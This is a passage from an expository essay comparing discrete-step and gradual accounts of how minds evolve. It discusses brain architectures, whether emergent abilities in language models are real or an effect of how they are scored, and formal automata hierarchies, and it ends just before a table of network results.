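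Saberi doubts that the dilemma refutes Ginsburg and Jablonka. An animal with a flexible brain may find a new way to learn by trying many responses and keeping the ones that work. Selection can then favour genes that make this learning easier, and the brain's structure changes to suit. In that case the ability is useful from the start, even in a primitive form. Saberi also notes that what counts as efficient depends on an animal's behaviour and surroundings. This is a good objection to explaining transitions by efficiency alone, but it doesn't affect the proposal to classify minds by structure.

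### Five architectures

The simplest of the five architectures is decentralised. A hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has a net of nerve cells but no brain, and signals pass mainly between sensing cells and the muscles near them. Animals with this architecture can learn by habituation and sensitisation, and in some cases by simple association. Nerve nets could have spread because they coordinate a large body faster than chemicals diffusing through it. Once a net existed, parts of it could specialise. Hydras have three separate networks, one that makes the body narrower, one that pulls it into a ball and one that stretches it in response to light.

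In a centralised architecture, such as a flatworm's, a brain near the main sense organs gathers information and sends commands along nerve cords to the body. Information flows mostly one way. This arrangement saves wiring. Connecting ten organs directly to one another takes 45 links, and an eleventh organ adds ten more. Connecting each organ only to a central hub takes ten links, and an eleventh organ adds just one. Because information from different senses meets in one place, worms can learn about combinations of stimuli and the context in which something happens. But an injury to the hub can disable the whole animal.

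Insects have a recurrent architecture, in which the results of later processing return to earlier stages. A signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone, which gives the insect a working memory and lets it learn how events at different times are related. When an insect turns, its brain can also use a copy of the movement command to cancel the apparent motion of its surroundings. Loops save space and energy because they can use the same layer ten times for processing that would require ten layers in a one-way network. However, a loop takes longer, and recurrent networks are harder to train.

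Vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses have a laminated architecture, in which several systems of loops run in parallel and influence one another. Bird brains do this with clusters of cells rather than the layers the name suggests. In mammals, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select goals, while loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movements needed to reach them. With practice, control of a movement partly shifts from the cortex to the cerebellum. Laminated brains can produce complex sequences and predict the consequences of actions, possibly including those of other animals, over several timescales. They also have spare pathways, so one can take on a new function while another performs the old one.

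The last architecture, which Barron and colleagues describe in humans, is reflective. Just as a reflective computer program can read and change its own code, a reflective brain can represent its own control flow and change it to suit the task. Someone who hears "check the mirror before you signal" can reorder the steps of driving without trial and error. People can therefore learn better ways to approach a problem as well as its solution. Barron and colleagues connect this ability with language and with the mental programs that Dehaene's group proposed, but don't say whether language or reflection came first.

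They think efficiency drove all five transitions, but they explain in detail how it could have done so only for the first three. For lamination, they mention that several processes can share one representation, which is efficient but can cause interference. For reflection, the main benefit they describe is better performance on new and complex tasks. That is a new ability, so their own dilemma applies to the last transition.

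### What is left of the staircase

Barron and colleagues deny that transitions have to be sudden, dramatic or inevitable. In their account, each transition depends on earlier ones, but animals with later architectures aren't better. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and honeybees can find their way around after a few short flights. They picture the history of brains as a tree, in which many lineages kept simple nervous systems because those suited their way of life.

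The staircase picture now holds mainly for the order of the steps. Loops, for example, are an advantage only in a brain that already has a central network. Macphail wanted this kind of reason from anyone who claimed that minds had to evolve through fixed levels. Barron and colleagues also expect lineages to return to an earlier architecture only rarely, since it could not easily perform functions that evolved later. But some may have done so. Penis worms seem to have lost their brains, according to Birch and colleagues, and Nejad Kourki suggests that placozoans, microscopic flat animals without neurons, may descend from ancestors that had them.

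These architectures don't all meet the strict definition of a step-class. Barron and colleagues say that a one-way network must use more space to do what a recurrent network can do by taking more time. For any fixed number of rounds, a worm's brain could in principle match a recurrent network by adding layers, but the resources those layers would require prevent this. Voudouris and colleagues trained networks on short strings and found that the difference in performance can be small.

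The theory makes a stronger case that lineages differ in which abilities they can evolve. But it concerns how likely a lineage is to evolve particular abilities, which is a matter of degree, so it doesn't establish a gap that no amount of growth could close.

The list also places goldfish, crows and chimpanzees in the same class. If the list is right, the differences between them come from having more or less of the same features, or from smaller changes in design. This is close to Macphail's view that a single step separates humans from all other vertebrates.

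### Do nervous systems fall into five types?

Nervous systems don't fit neatly into these types. Barron and colleagues call the nematode's brain feed-forward but acknowledge that it has recurrent connections. The classification therefore depends on how much of the signalling runs backwards, and they don't say how much would make a brain recurrent. The border between recurrent and laminated brains is also unclear, since the fruit fly already has several interconnected loops.

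The first two types also overlap. Barron and colleagues use a flatworm as their example of a centralised nervous system, whereas Nejad Kourki groups flatworms with jellyfish and other animals whose nervous systems have little integration. Hydras and jellyfish are both cnidarians, and some cnidarians have clusters of neurons, a nerve ring around the mouth, or sense organs with their own local processing. Nejad Kourki describes integration as a spectrum from local to global, so an animal can be more or less centralised.

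The types could still be useful despite their blurred borders. Saberi compares them to biological species, which are useful categories although they lack sharp boundaries. The types are useful if certain properties tend to occur together, so that researchers who know some of them can predict the rest. The distinction would be informative if most brains had either very few loops or a great many, even with a few intermediate cases, but arbitrary if brains were spread evenly between the extremes. We would need wiring maps from many more species to find out.

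Another criticism is that the list of transitions mixes different kinds of change. Critics of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry complained that some of their transitions joined small units into larger ones, as when cells formed bodies, while others changed how organisms store or pass on information, as language did. Saberi thinks both theories of cognition avoid this problem because each uses one criterion throughout, which is the type of learning for Ginsburg and Jablonka and computational architecture for Barron and colleagues.

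But architecture covers several things. Centralisation and recurrence concern how neurons are connected, and lamination concerns how systems of loops work together. Reflection depends on what the brain's signals represent, which a wiring map might not reveal. The number of steps also depends heavily on the criterion. Barron and colleagues say there were at least five transitions, while *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) offers 13 hypotheses about abilities that emerged on the way to humans.

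Saberi believes the two lists of five roughly match, while Barron and colleagues see no easy mapping between their transitions and other people's. Evidence from goldfish and worms supports Barron and colleagues. If goldfish are capable of unlimited associative learning but not imagination, they are at Ginsburg and Jablonka's third stage, yet they have the fourth of Barron and colleagues' architectures. Barron and colleagues also report that worms with centralised brains can learn about compound stimuli, which Ginsburg and Jablonka expect only at the third stage.

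Nejad Kourki's 2025 proposal has three stages. The first, before neurons evolved, is a "transition zero" that Barron and colleagues leave out. Sponges have no neurons, but they can contract their bodies in a kind of sneeze, using slow chemical signals between cells. Placozoans change shape to form a temporary pouch for digesting food. If these behaviors count as early forms of cognition, the nerve net was a faster way to do something animals could already do.

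He also includes hormones, which a map of neural connections leaves out. When a vertebrate is frightened, neurons produce a response within seconds, but hormones can prolong it for hours. His later stages match the first two transitions of Barron and colleagues fairly well. After that, he follows how cells form tissues and organs, while they follow how information moves. Their approach is more useful for comparing minds because the movement of information bears more directly on what an animal can remember and learn. But his examples make it harder to see the arrival of neurons as the point where minds began.

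The step to reflection matters most to Penn and colleagues' dispute with Cantlon and Piantadosi, and it has the weakest support. Barron and colleagues use wiring maps to distinguish the fly from the nematode. For humans they point to the frontal lobes, but they offer no comparable map distinguishing a human brain from a chimpanzee's.

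## Sudden gains in language models: real jumps or effects of measurement, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can enlarge a neural network while keeping its design, which they can't do with a chimpanzee's brain. Language models therefore come closer than animals to a direct test of what growth alone can do. In the first systematic experiments, performance improved very smoothly with size. In later ones, large models had abilities that small models seemed to lack entirely, and researchers still disagree about whether those jumps are real.

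Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The training texts contained between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and predicts. The loss on a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the average loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* through a power law,

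*L* = (*N*₀/*N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶,

where *N*₀ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, however large the model already is, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. The loss also fell smoothly with more data and more computing power. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones.

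These results fit the continuous view well, but the loss is an average over every kind of text. Very few tokens in internet text are answers to sums, so a model could suddenly learn to add without visibly changing its average loss.

### Abilities that stay at chance and then rise

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which performance on a particular task did seem to jump. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to solve a new problem without further training. Small models did no better than chance, sometimes over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then the scores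 rose steeply. Some of their examples are:

| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Solving mathematical word problems better with a chain of thought than without | LaMDA | 68 billion |
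| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On the benchmark that includes three-digit addition, Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to rise above chance, five times as many as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues also expected better training data to reduce the size needed. In another of their examples, instruction tuning (further training on tasks written as instructions) made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got it to work in smaller models with a different design.

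GPT-3 failed the word-meaning test in the last row of the table at every size up to 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its training objective or its design, since it reads text in only one direction. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google then built PaLM, which also reads in one direction, and its performance rose significantly between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so increasing the size was enough. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli make a similar inference when they attribute the failures of apes to a missing system, but researchers cannot test that inference by scaling up an ape's brain.

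### Ten tokens right at once

Many of the tests on the list give no credit for an answer that is almost right. Wei and colleagues saw that this could be a problem, so on six tasks they also measured the probability models gave to the correct answer. By this measure, small models improved steadily while their scores stayed near chance. In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, developed this observation into a general explanation of the jumps.

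Suppose the answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Under exact match, the answer counts as correct only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability *p*¹⁰. A measure that gives partial credit is the average number of wrong tokens, 10(1 − *p*).

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
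|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer mistakes per answer, but its exact-match score only reaches 11%. Raising *p* to 0.99 removes about two more mistakes per answer and lifts the score to 90%. The model improves steadily, but a graph of its exact-match scores would show a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

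Small test sets make the flat stretch look even flatter. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which would make it appear to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only exact matches with the correct answer counted, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When the team scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, performance improved smoothly. When they added many more test questions, every model, including the smallest, did better than chance even under exact match.

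They could not query most of the other models on which researchers had reported jumps, so they analysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two measures: exact match, or a multiple-choice score that gives a point if the model rates the correct option as the most probable. The team also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability all at once.

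The best-known example of a jump, in three-digit addition, shows no sign of one once we allow for the scoring and for the missing model sizes in between. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Suppose for simplicity that each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently. The chance of getting one digit right is then the cube root of the score, which gives 22%, 43% and 93%. The step from 6 to 13 billion parameters is about one doubling, and the step from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. Per doubling, the score for whole answers rises by 6 points in the first step and 19 in the second, which looks like a sudden acceleration, but the chance of getting a digit right rises by 19 points and then by 13.

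The same arithmetic applies to animals, as in the three-stage puzzle box that only children finished. A subject that passes each stage half the time will finish the box about one time in eight, while one that passes each stage nine times in ten will finish about three times in four. A gap in final success can therefore come from a difference in reliability at every stage, even if animals can pass each one.

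### What partial credit can and cannot reveal

The explanation has limits, some of which Schaeffer and colleagues state. Tokens in an answer are not independent, since one misunderstanding can make all of them wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues also write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they do not claim that large language models cannot have such abilities.

A more serious problem is that partial credit may reward something other than the ability being tested. When two numbers are added, the last digit of the sum depends only on their last digits. A model that adds each column correctly but never carries will therefore always get the last digit right, and some of the others too. As models grow, they could pick up several such shortcuts, and the number of correct digits could rise smoothly before any model learns to carry. The curve would be an accurate count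 of correct digits, but it would not show that the small models had some ability to add. Scoring by exact match can make gradual progress look sudden, but partial credit can hide the point at which models learn a new method.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under an all-or-nothing measure but gradually under a finer one. The answer depends on the purpose. Someone who needs correct sums can reasonably treat 1% accuracy as no ability and 80% as a useful one. For the dispute about minds, the important question is whether the larger model computes the answer differently than the smaller one, and no score on its outputs can settle that.

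Krakauer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the study of complex systems. They would reserve the word "emergence" for when a network forms a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description of what it does. Their main example is fluids, because we can predict a flow from its mass, length, pressure and time without following each molecule. They don't require the change to be abrupt, and they don't accept a sudden rise on a benchmark as sufficient evidence. This criterion is better than the shape of a performance curve but much harder to apply, because it requires looking inside the network.

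The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also thinks the argument about measurement misses the point. A single artificial neuron does only simple arithmetic, so an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the network as a whole and not to any part of it. He therefore calls such abilities genuinely emergent. He may be right, but an ability that belongs to the whole network can still improve by small amounts, so his argument doesn't settle whether abilities improve in steps or gradually.

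### A threshold in the loss

The strongest evidence against the measurement explanation comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models of up to 32 billion parameters with the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies of the larger models during training, gave the models 12 tests, and plotted the scores against the loss instead of the number of parameters.

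On eight of the tests, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these four were collections of exam questions, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. The others were a set of mathematical word problems and its Chinese translation. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all began to beat chance at about the same loss. The question format probably doesn't explain the delay, because models improved from the start on a reading test that also used multiple choice and solved examples.

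Du and colleagues then checked whether the threshold would disappear under a continuous measure. For the two exam tests, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct option, and this also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, was more complicated. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

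(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

while a model that is certain of a wrong option scores 2. A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. This is roughly what Du and colleagues observed. The score improved before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 that any model could get by spreading its probabilities evenly. Some of the smooth progress that other researchers have found with this measure could have the same cause.

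So all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain at least two of the thresholds. But the team didn't apply continuous measures to the mathematical problems, where exact-match scoring might matter more. A loss of 2.2 also has no general meaning, because loss depends on the training text and how a model divides it into tokens.

At these thresholds, performance went from flat to climbing gradually as the loss fell further, without a sudden leap. Any model that trained long enough to reach the threshold began to improve, including one with 1.5 billion parameters. The results closely fit the definition of a threshold effect and don't support the idea of a gap that growth cannot cross. Size isn't the quantity that matters most, either. Du and colleagues point out that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better text.

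The jumps on different tests may also share a single cause. Krakauer and colleagues mention a proposal that models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt and at following instructions as they get larger. Many tests depend on examples, so one gradual improvement could raise many scores together. This might explain why four quite different tests had nearly the same threshold, but it doesn't explain why the reading test, which also came with examples, had none.

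### Jumps in size and jumps in training

The jumps that Wei and colleagues list are differences between models of different sizes. A jump can also happen during training, in one network whose size and design stay the same. The first kind is like the difference between an ape and a human, and the second is like a child beginning to pass the false-belief task. Both might involve a sudden change, but we can't infer from the child's success what a larger ape could do.

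A jump during training doesn't imply a jump with model size, or vice versa. If every model, large or small, suddenly learned a skill after reading 4 billion tokens, each training curve would have a jump, but fully trained models would show no effect of size. If instead every model improved gradually but small ones leveled off before reaching a useful score, the finished models would differ sharply even though none had changed suddenly during training.

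Chance complicates both comparisons. Havlík cites a finding that changing one of a network's starting values by about one part in ten billion can affect the result as much as starting again from new random values. Two models of the same size might therefore acquire a skill at different times, or only one might acquire it. If researchers train just one model of each size, which is common with very large models because of the cost, chance can produce an apparent jump.

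### How an induction head forms

The best-understood change during training involves a circuit, a group of components that carry out one computation together. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later the word "Ms" appears again. A good prediction for the next word is "Okafor". A transformer can make it with two attention heads in different layers:

- In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Okafor" now also holds the information that "Ms" preceded it.
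- In the later layer, when the model reaches the second "Ms", an induction head looks for earlier positions that hold the record "Ms". It finds "Okafor" and makes that word more probable as the next one.

The circuit works for a name that never occurred in the training text, because it matches whatever token is there. Its rule is "if Y followed X before, predict Y after X again", where X and Y can be any tokens. This also solves the ABAB sequence from the discussion of memory slots, since after ABA the circuit predicts B. Penn and colleagues would probably object that the circuit only detects repetition and does not represent roles. Still, the network learned a rule over variables by itself, and researchers have since looked for circuits that apply more abstract rules.

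The two heads must be in different layers because the second uses what the first has written. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that a model with no attention layers can learn only which token tends to follow which. A model with one attention layer can also use a token from further back, for example by predicting "mind" after "in" if "keep" came earlier, but the induction circuit requires a second layer.

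In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers to find out when these circuits form. Kendiukhov reports that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as its induction heads formed. Olsson's team measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it. This advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) before the change to about 0.4 afterwards. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on, compared with at most 1.16 times before the change.

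This is good evidence of a phase change in training, because an identifiable new mechanism appears together with a change in what the model can do. It is poor evidence that increasing size causes jumps, because models of different sizes changed at about the same point in training and reached about the same level. The only break with size is between one-layer and two-layer models. Adding a layer to a one-layer model would give it this circuit, but widening it never would. Whether the break separates two discrete classes therefore depends on whether extra layers count as growth or as a new design.

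Induction heads also can't explain the thresholds that Du and colleagues found. These heads form within the first 5 billion tokens of training, but many of their smaller models still scored close to chance on the four difficult tests after training on hundreds of billions. Those tests may require a model to use patterns from earlier in the text, but that ability clearly isn't enough to do well on them.

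Other circuits may develop in both fast and slow stages. Kendiukhov describes research on how models store new facts, in which a rough, inefficient circuit forms quickly and training then gradually improves it without changing its main structure. Someone who measured only accuracy might see steady improvement and miss the sudden change in structure.

### Learning the rule long after the answers

Alethea Power and colleagues discovered a stranger kind of delay, which they called grokking (summarised in Hong and Hong, 2025, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*). They trained small networks on some of the possible sums in modular arithmetic and tested them on the rest. Modular arithmetic works like the hours on a clock, so 8 plus 7 is 3. The networks soon answered the training sums almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the new ones. After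 much more training, they suddenly began to answer the new sums correctly too.

A network can do well on the training sums by memorising them or by finding the rule, but only the rule works for new sums. Grokking therefore looks like a switch from one mechanism to the other, which is the kind of change that defenders of discrete steps are looking for. But Hong and Hong also describe later work in which the circuits for the rule developed gradually while the test score stayed flat, and the score rose only once the circuits were developed enough. If so, a gradual change in mechanism produced the sudden change in behaviour.

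It's not clear how far findings about grokking apply to large language models. The networks in the original experiment saw the same few sums over and over. Du and colleagues note that large models, by contrast, usually haven't yet learned all they could from their training text. A large model might still thoroughly learn one pattern, such as addition, while most of the text remains hard to predict. It could then suddenly begin to apply the rule to new sums even though its overall loss was falling smoothly.

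Hong and Hong looked for a phase change in a very small language model, with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's writing to produce text one character at a time. They tracked the length of its words, the range of its vocabulary, and how many of its words were real. At one point early in training, several of these measures changed together as the output went from random fragments to recognisable words, but this shift was not visible in the loss.

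They believe their measures avoid Schaeffer and colleagues' objection because the measures are continuous. This is doubtful, because a word is correct only if every letter is correct. If a model gets each letter right with probability 0.8, about 33% of its five-letter words will be right, and at 0.95 about 77% will be. Steady progress in spelling could therefore produce a fairly sudden increase in real words. The result also comes from only one small model and one small collection of text, so it is much weaker evidence than the induction heads, where researchers could identify the mechanism.

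Networks that process images also show hints of an internal change. As these networks get larger, their loss on new examples can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Krakauer and colleagues don't regard the pattern itself as evidence of emergence, since simple statistical models show it too. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistical structure of a network's weights changes in kind at the point where the loss peaks. If this holds up in other networks, it would be evidence of an internal change, which performance curves can't provide.

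### Skills learned whole, in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why networks' average loss falls smoothly even if they acquire some abilities suddenly. It rests on three assumptions. First, what a network learns consists of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and the network either has a given piece or doesn't. Second, networks learn the most useful pieces first. Third, how often each piece is needed to predict text follows a power law, so a few are needed constantly and most are needed rarely.

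A small calculation shows how these steps add up to a curve. In this example, each token depends on exactly one skill, and the *k*th most common skill is needed for a share 0.608/*k*² of all tokens. The most common skill is therefore needed for 60.8% of tokens, the next for 15.2% and the third for 6.8%, and the shares of all the skills add up to 100%. Each token's loss is one unit higher until the model learns the skill it depends on, so a model with no skills has an average extra loss of 1. Learning the most common skill lowers this to 1 − 0.608 = 0.392.

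| Skills learned | Extra loss that remains | Drop in extra loss from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

Once a model has learned at least ten skills, learning ten times as many cuts the extra loss to about a tenth, which is a power law. The model learns each skill in a single step, but by the hundredth skill, each step lowers the average extra loss by only 1%. Steps that small would be invisible on a graph.

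In general, if the frequencies are proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), the extra loss after *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. The calculation above uses α = 1, which makes the loss fall much faster than it does in real language models. With a more realistic α of 0.083, ten times as many skills would remove only about 17% of the extra loss.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up about the same number of parameters. A network with ten times as many parameters can then hold ten times as many skills. But the network also has to see enough examples of each skill. In the calculation above, the hundredth skill is 100 times rarer than the tenth, so a network would need 100 times as much text to get from ten skills to a hundred.

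Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to work out whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. A separate part of the input showed which subtask it was. The most common subtask occurred about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The average loss followed a power law as the networks got larger or received more data. But on each subtask, networks failed below a certain size or amount of data and succeeded above it. The researchers had built the problem to have this structure, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it operates in language.

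Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence about language in Pythia, a family of models with the same design and training text, comparing sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They measured the loss on individual tokens and found that it dropped suddenly at one size for some tokens but improved at several sizes for most. They suggest that predicting most tokens depends on several skills, much as a person's height depends on many genes.

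That's possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any curve fits if a sudden drop indicates one skill and a gradual decline indicates many. To test the theory, researchers would have to identify the skills independently of the curves. Michaud and colleagues took a first step by automatically grouping tokens that seemed to draw on the same parts of a network. They tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed the power law they expected.

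The model's numerical predictions have had mixed success. If the exponent for parameters is α, the model implies an exponent of α/(α + 1) for data. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 for parameters, which implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model's predictions are accurate for size but usually underestimate how quickly the loss falls during training. The paper also offers an alternative in which the two exponents are equal, without claiming that it fully describes real networks.

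Even so, the quantisation model shows how networks could learn in steps and make sudden gains on particular tasks while their overall progress follows smooth scaling laws, so evidence of one pattern doesn't refute the other. The model also suggests that some jumps on benchmarks reflect a real change. If a task needs three skills that rank 5th, 40th and 900th in frequency, a network can't do it reliably until it has learned the rarest. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves call the hypothesis very interesting for this reason.

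The model offers less support for dividing minds into a few classes. Its steps resemble the many small discontinuities that Sloman expected between designs. But in the model, a network gains every new skill from more parameters or more training text, without a change in architecture, so by the strict definition none of these steps separates one step-class from another. A defender of step-classes would have to find a skill that no increase in parameters or data could add.

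### One index for many tests

Researchers still disagree about whether particular abilities improve suddenly or smoothly. In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues noted that some studies question how widely the finding of smooth improvement applies. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, was still rising steadily in 2026.

The index can't show whether the individual abilities behind it grew gradually, so this is weaker support for the continuous view than it seems. Suppose an index averages scores on 100 tests, and a new model arrives every week. If each model passes exactly one more test than the last, going from 0 to 100 on that test in a single week, the average rises by one point a week. The average rises at the same rate if each model instead scores one point higher on every test. Scores on particular tests, such as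 the ARC-AGI puzzles, have sometimes risen much faster than the index.

An average can also hide a jump that affects only a few tests. If a model suddenly went from 0 to 100 on two tests out of 100, the average would rise by two points, which is no more than two ordinary weeks' progress. The average would jump visibly only if many abilities appeared together. A steady index is therefore evidence against a single change that transforms every ability at once, but it provides little evidence about smaller steps.

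The index also does not isolate the effect of model size, because newer models differ from older ones in their training and their use of chains of thought. To isolate it, researchers need results on individual skills from a family of models that differ only in size. Pythia is such a family, but the largest model that Michaud and colleagues examined had 6.4 billion parameters, far below the sizes at which many of the jumps on Wei and colleagues' list occurred.

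## What a larger network of the same kind cannot compute, 2022 to 2026

A benchmark curve can show that an ability appeared at a certain size, but not that another ability would never appear at any size. Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a machine of a given design can't do something however large it gets. These proofs are the best formal argument for the view that minds fall into discrete classes.

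Most of the proofs concern recognition. A machine reads a string of symbols and has to accept it if it follows a certain pattern and reject it otherwise. In the 1950s Noam Chomsky ranked patterns by the kind of grammar that generates them, and each rank corresponds to a machine with a different kind of memory:

| Machine | Memory | A pattern it can recognise at every length, but the machine above it can't |
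|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine | Only its current state, one of a fixed number | (Lowest rank) AB repeated any number of times |
| Pushdown machine | A stack of any height, with only the top item in reach | *n* a's, then *n* b's |
| Linear-bounded machine | A tape in proportion to the input, readable anywhere | *n* a's, then *n* b's, then *n* c's |
| Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Some patterns that need more room than the input provides |

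A short proof shows why a finite-state machine can't handle the pattern in the second row. A machine with three states must be in one of them after reading zero, one, two and three a's. That makes four occasions but only three states, so at least two occasions share a state. If, for example, the machine is in the same state after one a as after three, it must treat whatever comes next in the same way, because its state is all it retains. So if it correctly accepts ab, it also accepts aaab, which is wrong. A machine with *k* states must likewise repeat a state somewhere between zero and *k* a's, so adding states can only delay the mistake until longer strings.

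A pushdown machine avoids the mistake by putting one item on the stack for each a and removing one for each b. It accepts the string if the stack is empty when the b's run out. The same instructions work for strings of any length. But once the machine has matched the b's, it has no record left to compare with the c's, so the third pattern needs a tape. Because a stack returns items in reverse order, it suits nested brackets such as [ { } ], which crows and children produced, but not crossed ones such as [ { ] } when there can be any number of pairs.

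These differences come from the kind of memory, not from faster or more reliable parts. Barron and colleagues cite this as a reason to compare brains by their memory and control flow.

Researchers soon tested animals on these patterns. In an experiment that Rogers and Hauser describe, tamarins easily mastered repetitions of AB but not a run of A's followed by an equal run of B's. (This was not the tamarin study that *Cognition* retracted.) Rogers and Pullum (2011) criticise the choice of patterns in *Aural pattern recognition experiments and the subregular hierarchy*, pointing out that people fail on the second pattern too. "People people left left" is grammatical, since it means that people whom other people left also left, but hardly anyone can follow four or five of each by ear. Repetitions of "ding dong" are so easy to recognise that success with them is little evidence of an ability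 to recognise finite-state patterns in general.

### Placing nervous systems on the hierarchy

In *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata* (2024), Klein and Barron proposed modelling each major transition by where a nervous system's effective computational architecture falls on this hierarchy. They inferred a brain's rank from its structure, using research on which patterns different artificial neural networks can recognise. According to *Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, a blog post by a developer of a set of sequence-learning tests, in their account of the five architectures the move from nerve nets to central brains leaves the rank unchanged, but loops and the later transitions allow more complex sequences.

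The proposal makes claims about steps easier to test, because each rank can handle patterns that lower ranks cannot. But we can infer little from an organism's rank about how it works inside. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* applies the hierarchy to plants. A Venus flytrap normally shuts only after an insect has touched its hairs twice in quick succession, so any model of its behaviour must include counting, at least to a small number. The flytrap therefore needs a more complex model than some other plants do, although it has no neurons.

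Fitch (2014), in *Toward a Computational Framework for Cognitive Biology*, argues that humans are much more inclined than most species to find tree structures in sequences. This requires more computational power than a finite-state machine has, so he infers that the human brain has some equivalent of a stack. Granger (2020), in *Toward the quantification of cognition*, attributes at most a stack to other animals and nested stacks to humans.

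Yet Granger also believes that the anatomy behind human language is consistent with pure allometric growth, in which the parts of a brain enlarge at different but predictable rates. According to *Sequential Structure All the Way Down*, he and Antonio Rodriguez suggested in 2016 that the hippocampus works as a stack, storing items as it replays recent activity forwards and retrieving them as it replays it backwards. Humans would then have reached a higher rank because their cortex grew so large relative to the hippocampus. This is speculative, but it shows how growth alone could raise a brain to a higher formal rank, without a new design.

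### Loops, gates and separate channels

Voudouris and colleagues tested whether changes in a network's structure bring the gains that Klein and Barron's proposal implies. They built 800 networks with 32 to 512 neurons in one to three layers. Some were feed-forward, some had loops, and some had loops with gates, which control how much of the previous state carries over to the next. They also built laminated versions, whose inner layers were split into two separate channels.

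The networks learned seven grammars. For each one, the team generated 500 grammatical and 500 ungrammatical strings from six letters. A finite-state machine can recognise the first five grammars at any length, while the last two come from the ranks that need a stack or a tape. The scores below are the percentages of test strings that the team estimated each type would classify correctly, after adjusting for the number of neurons and layers:

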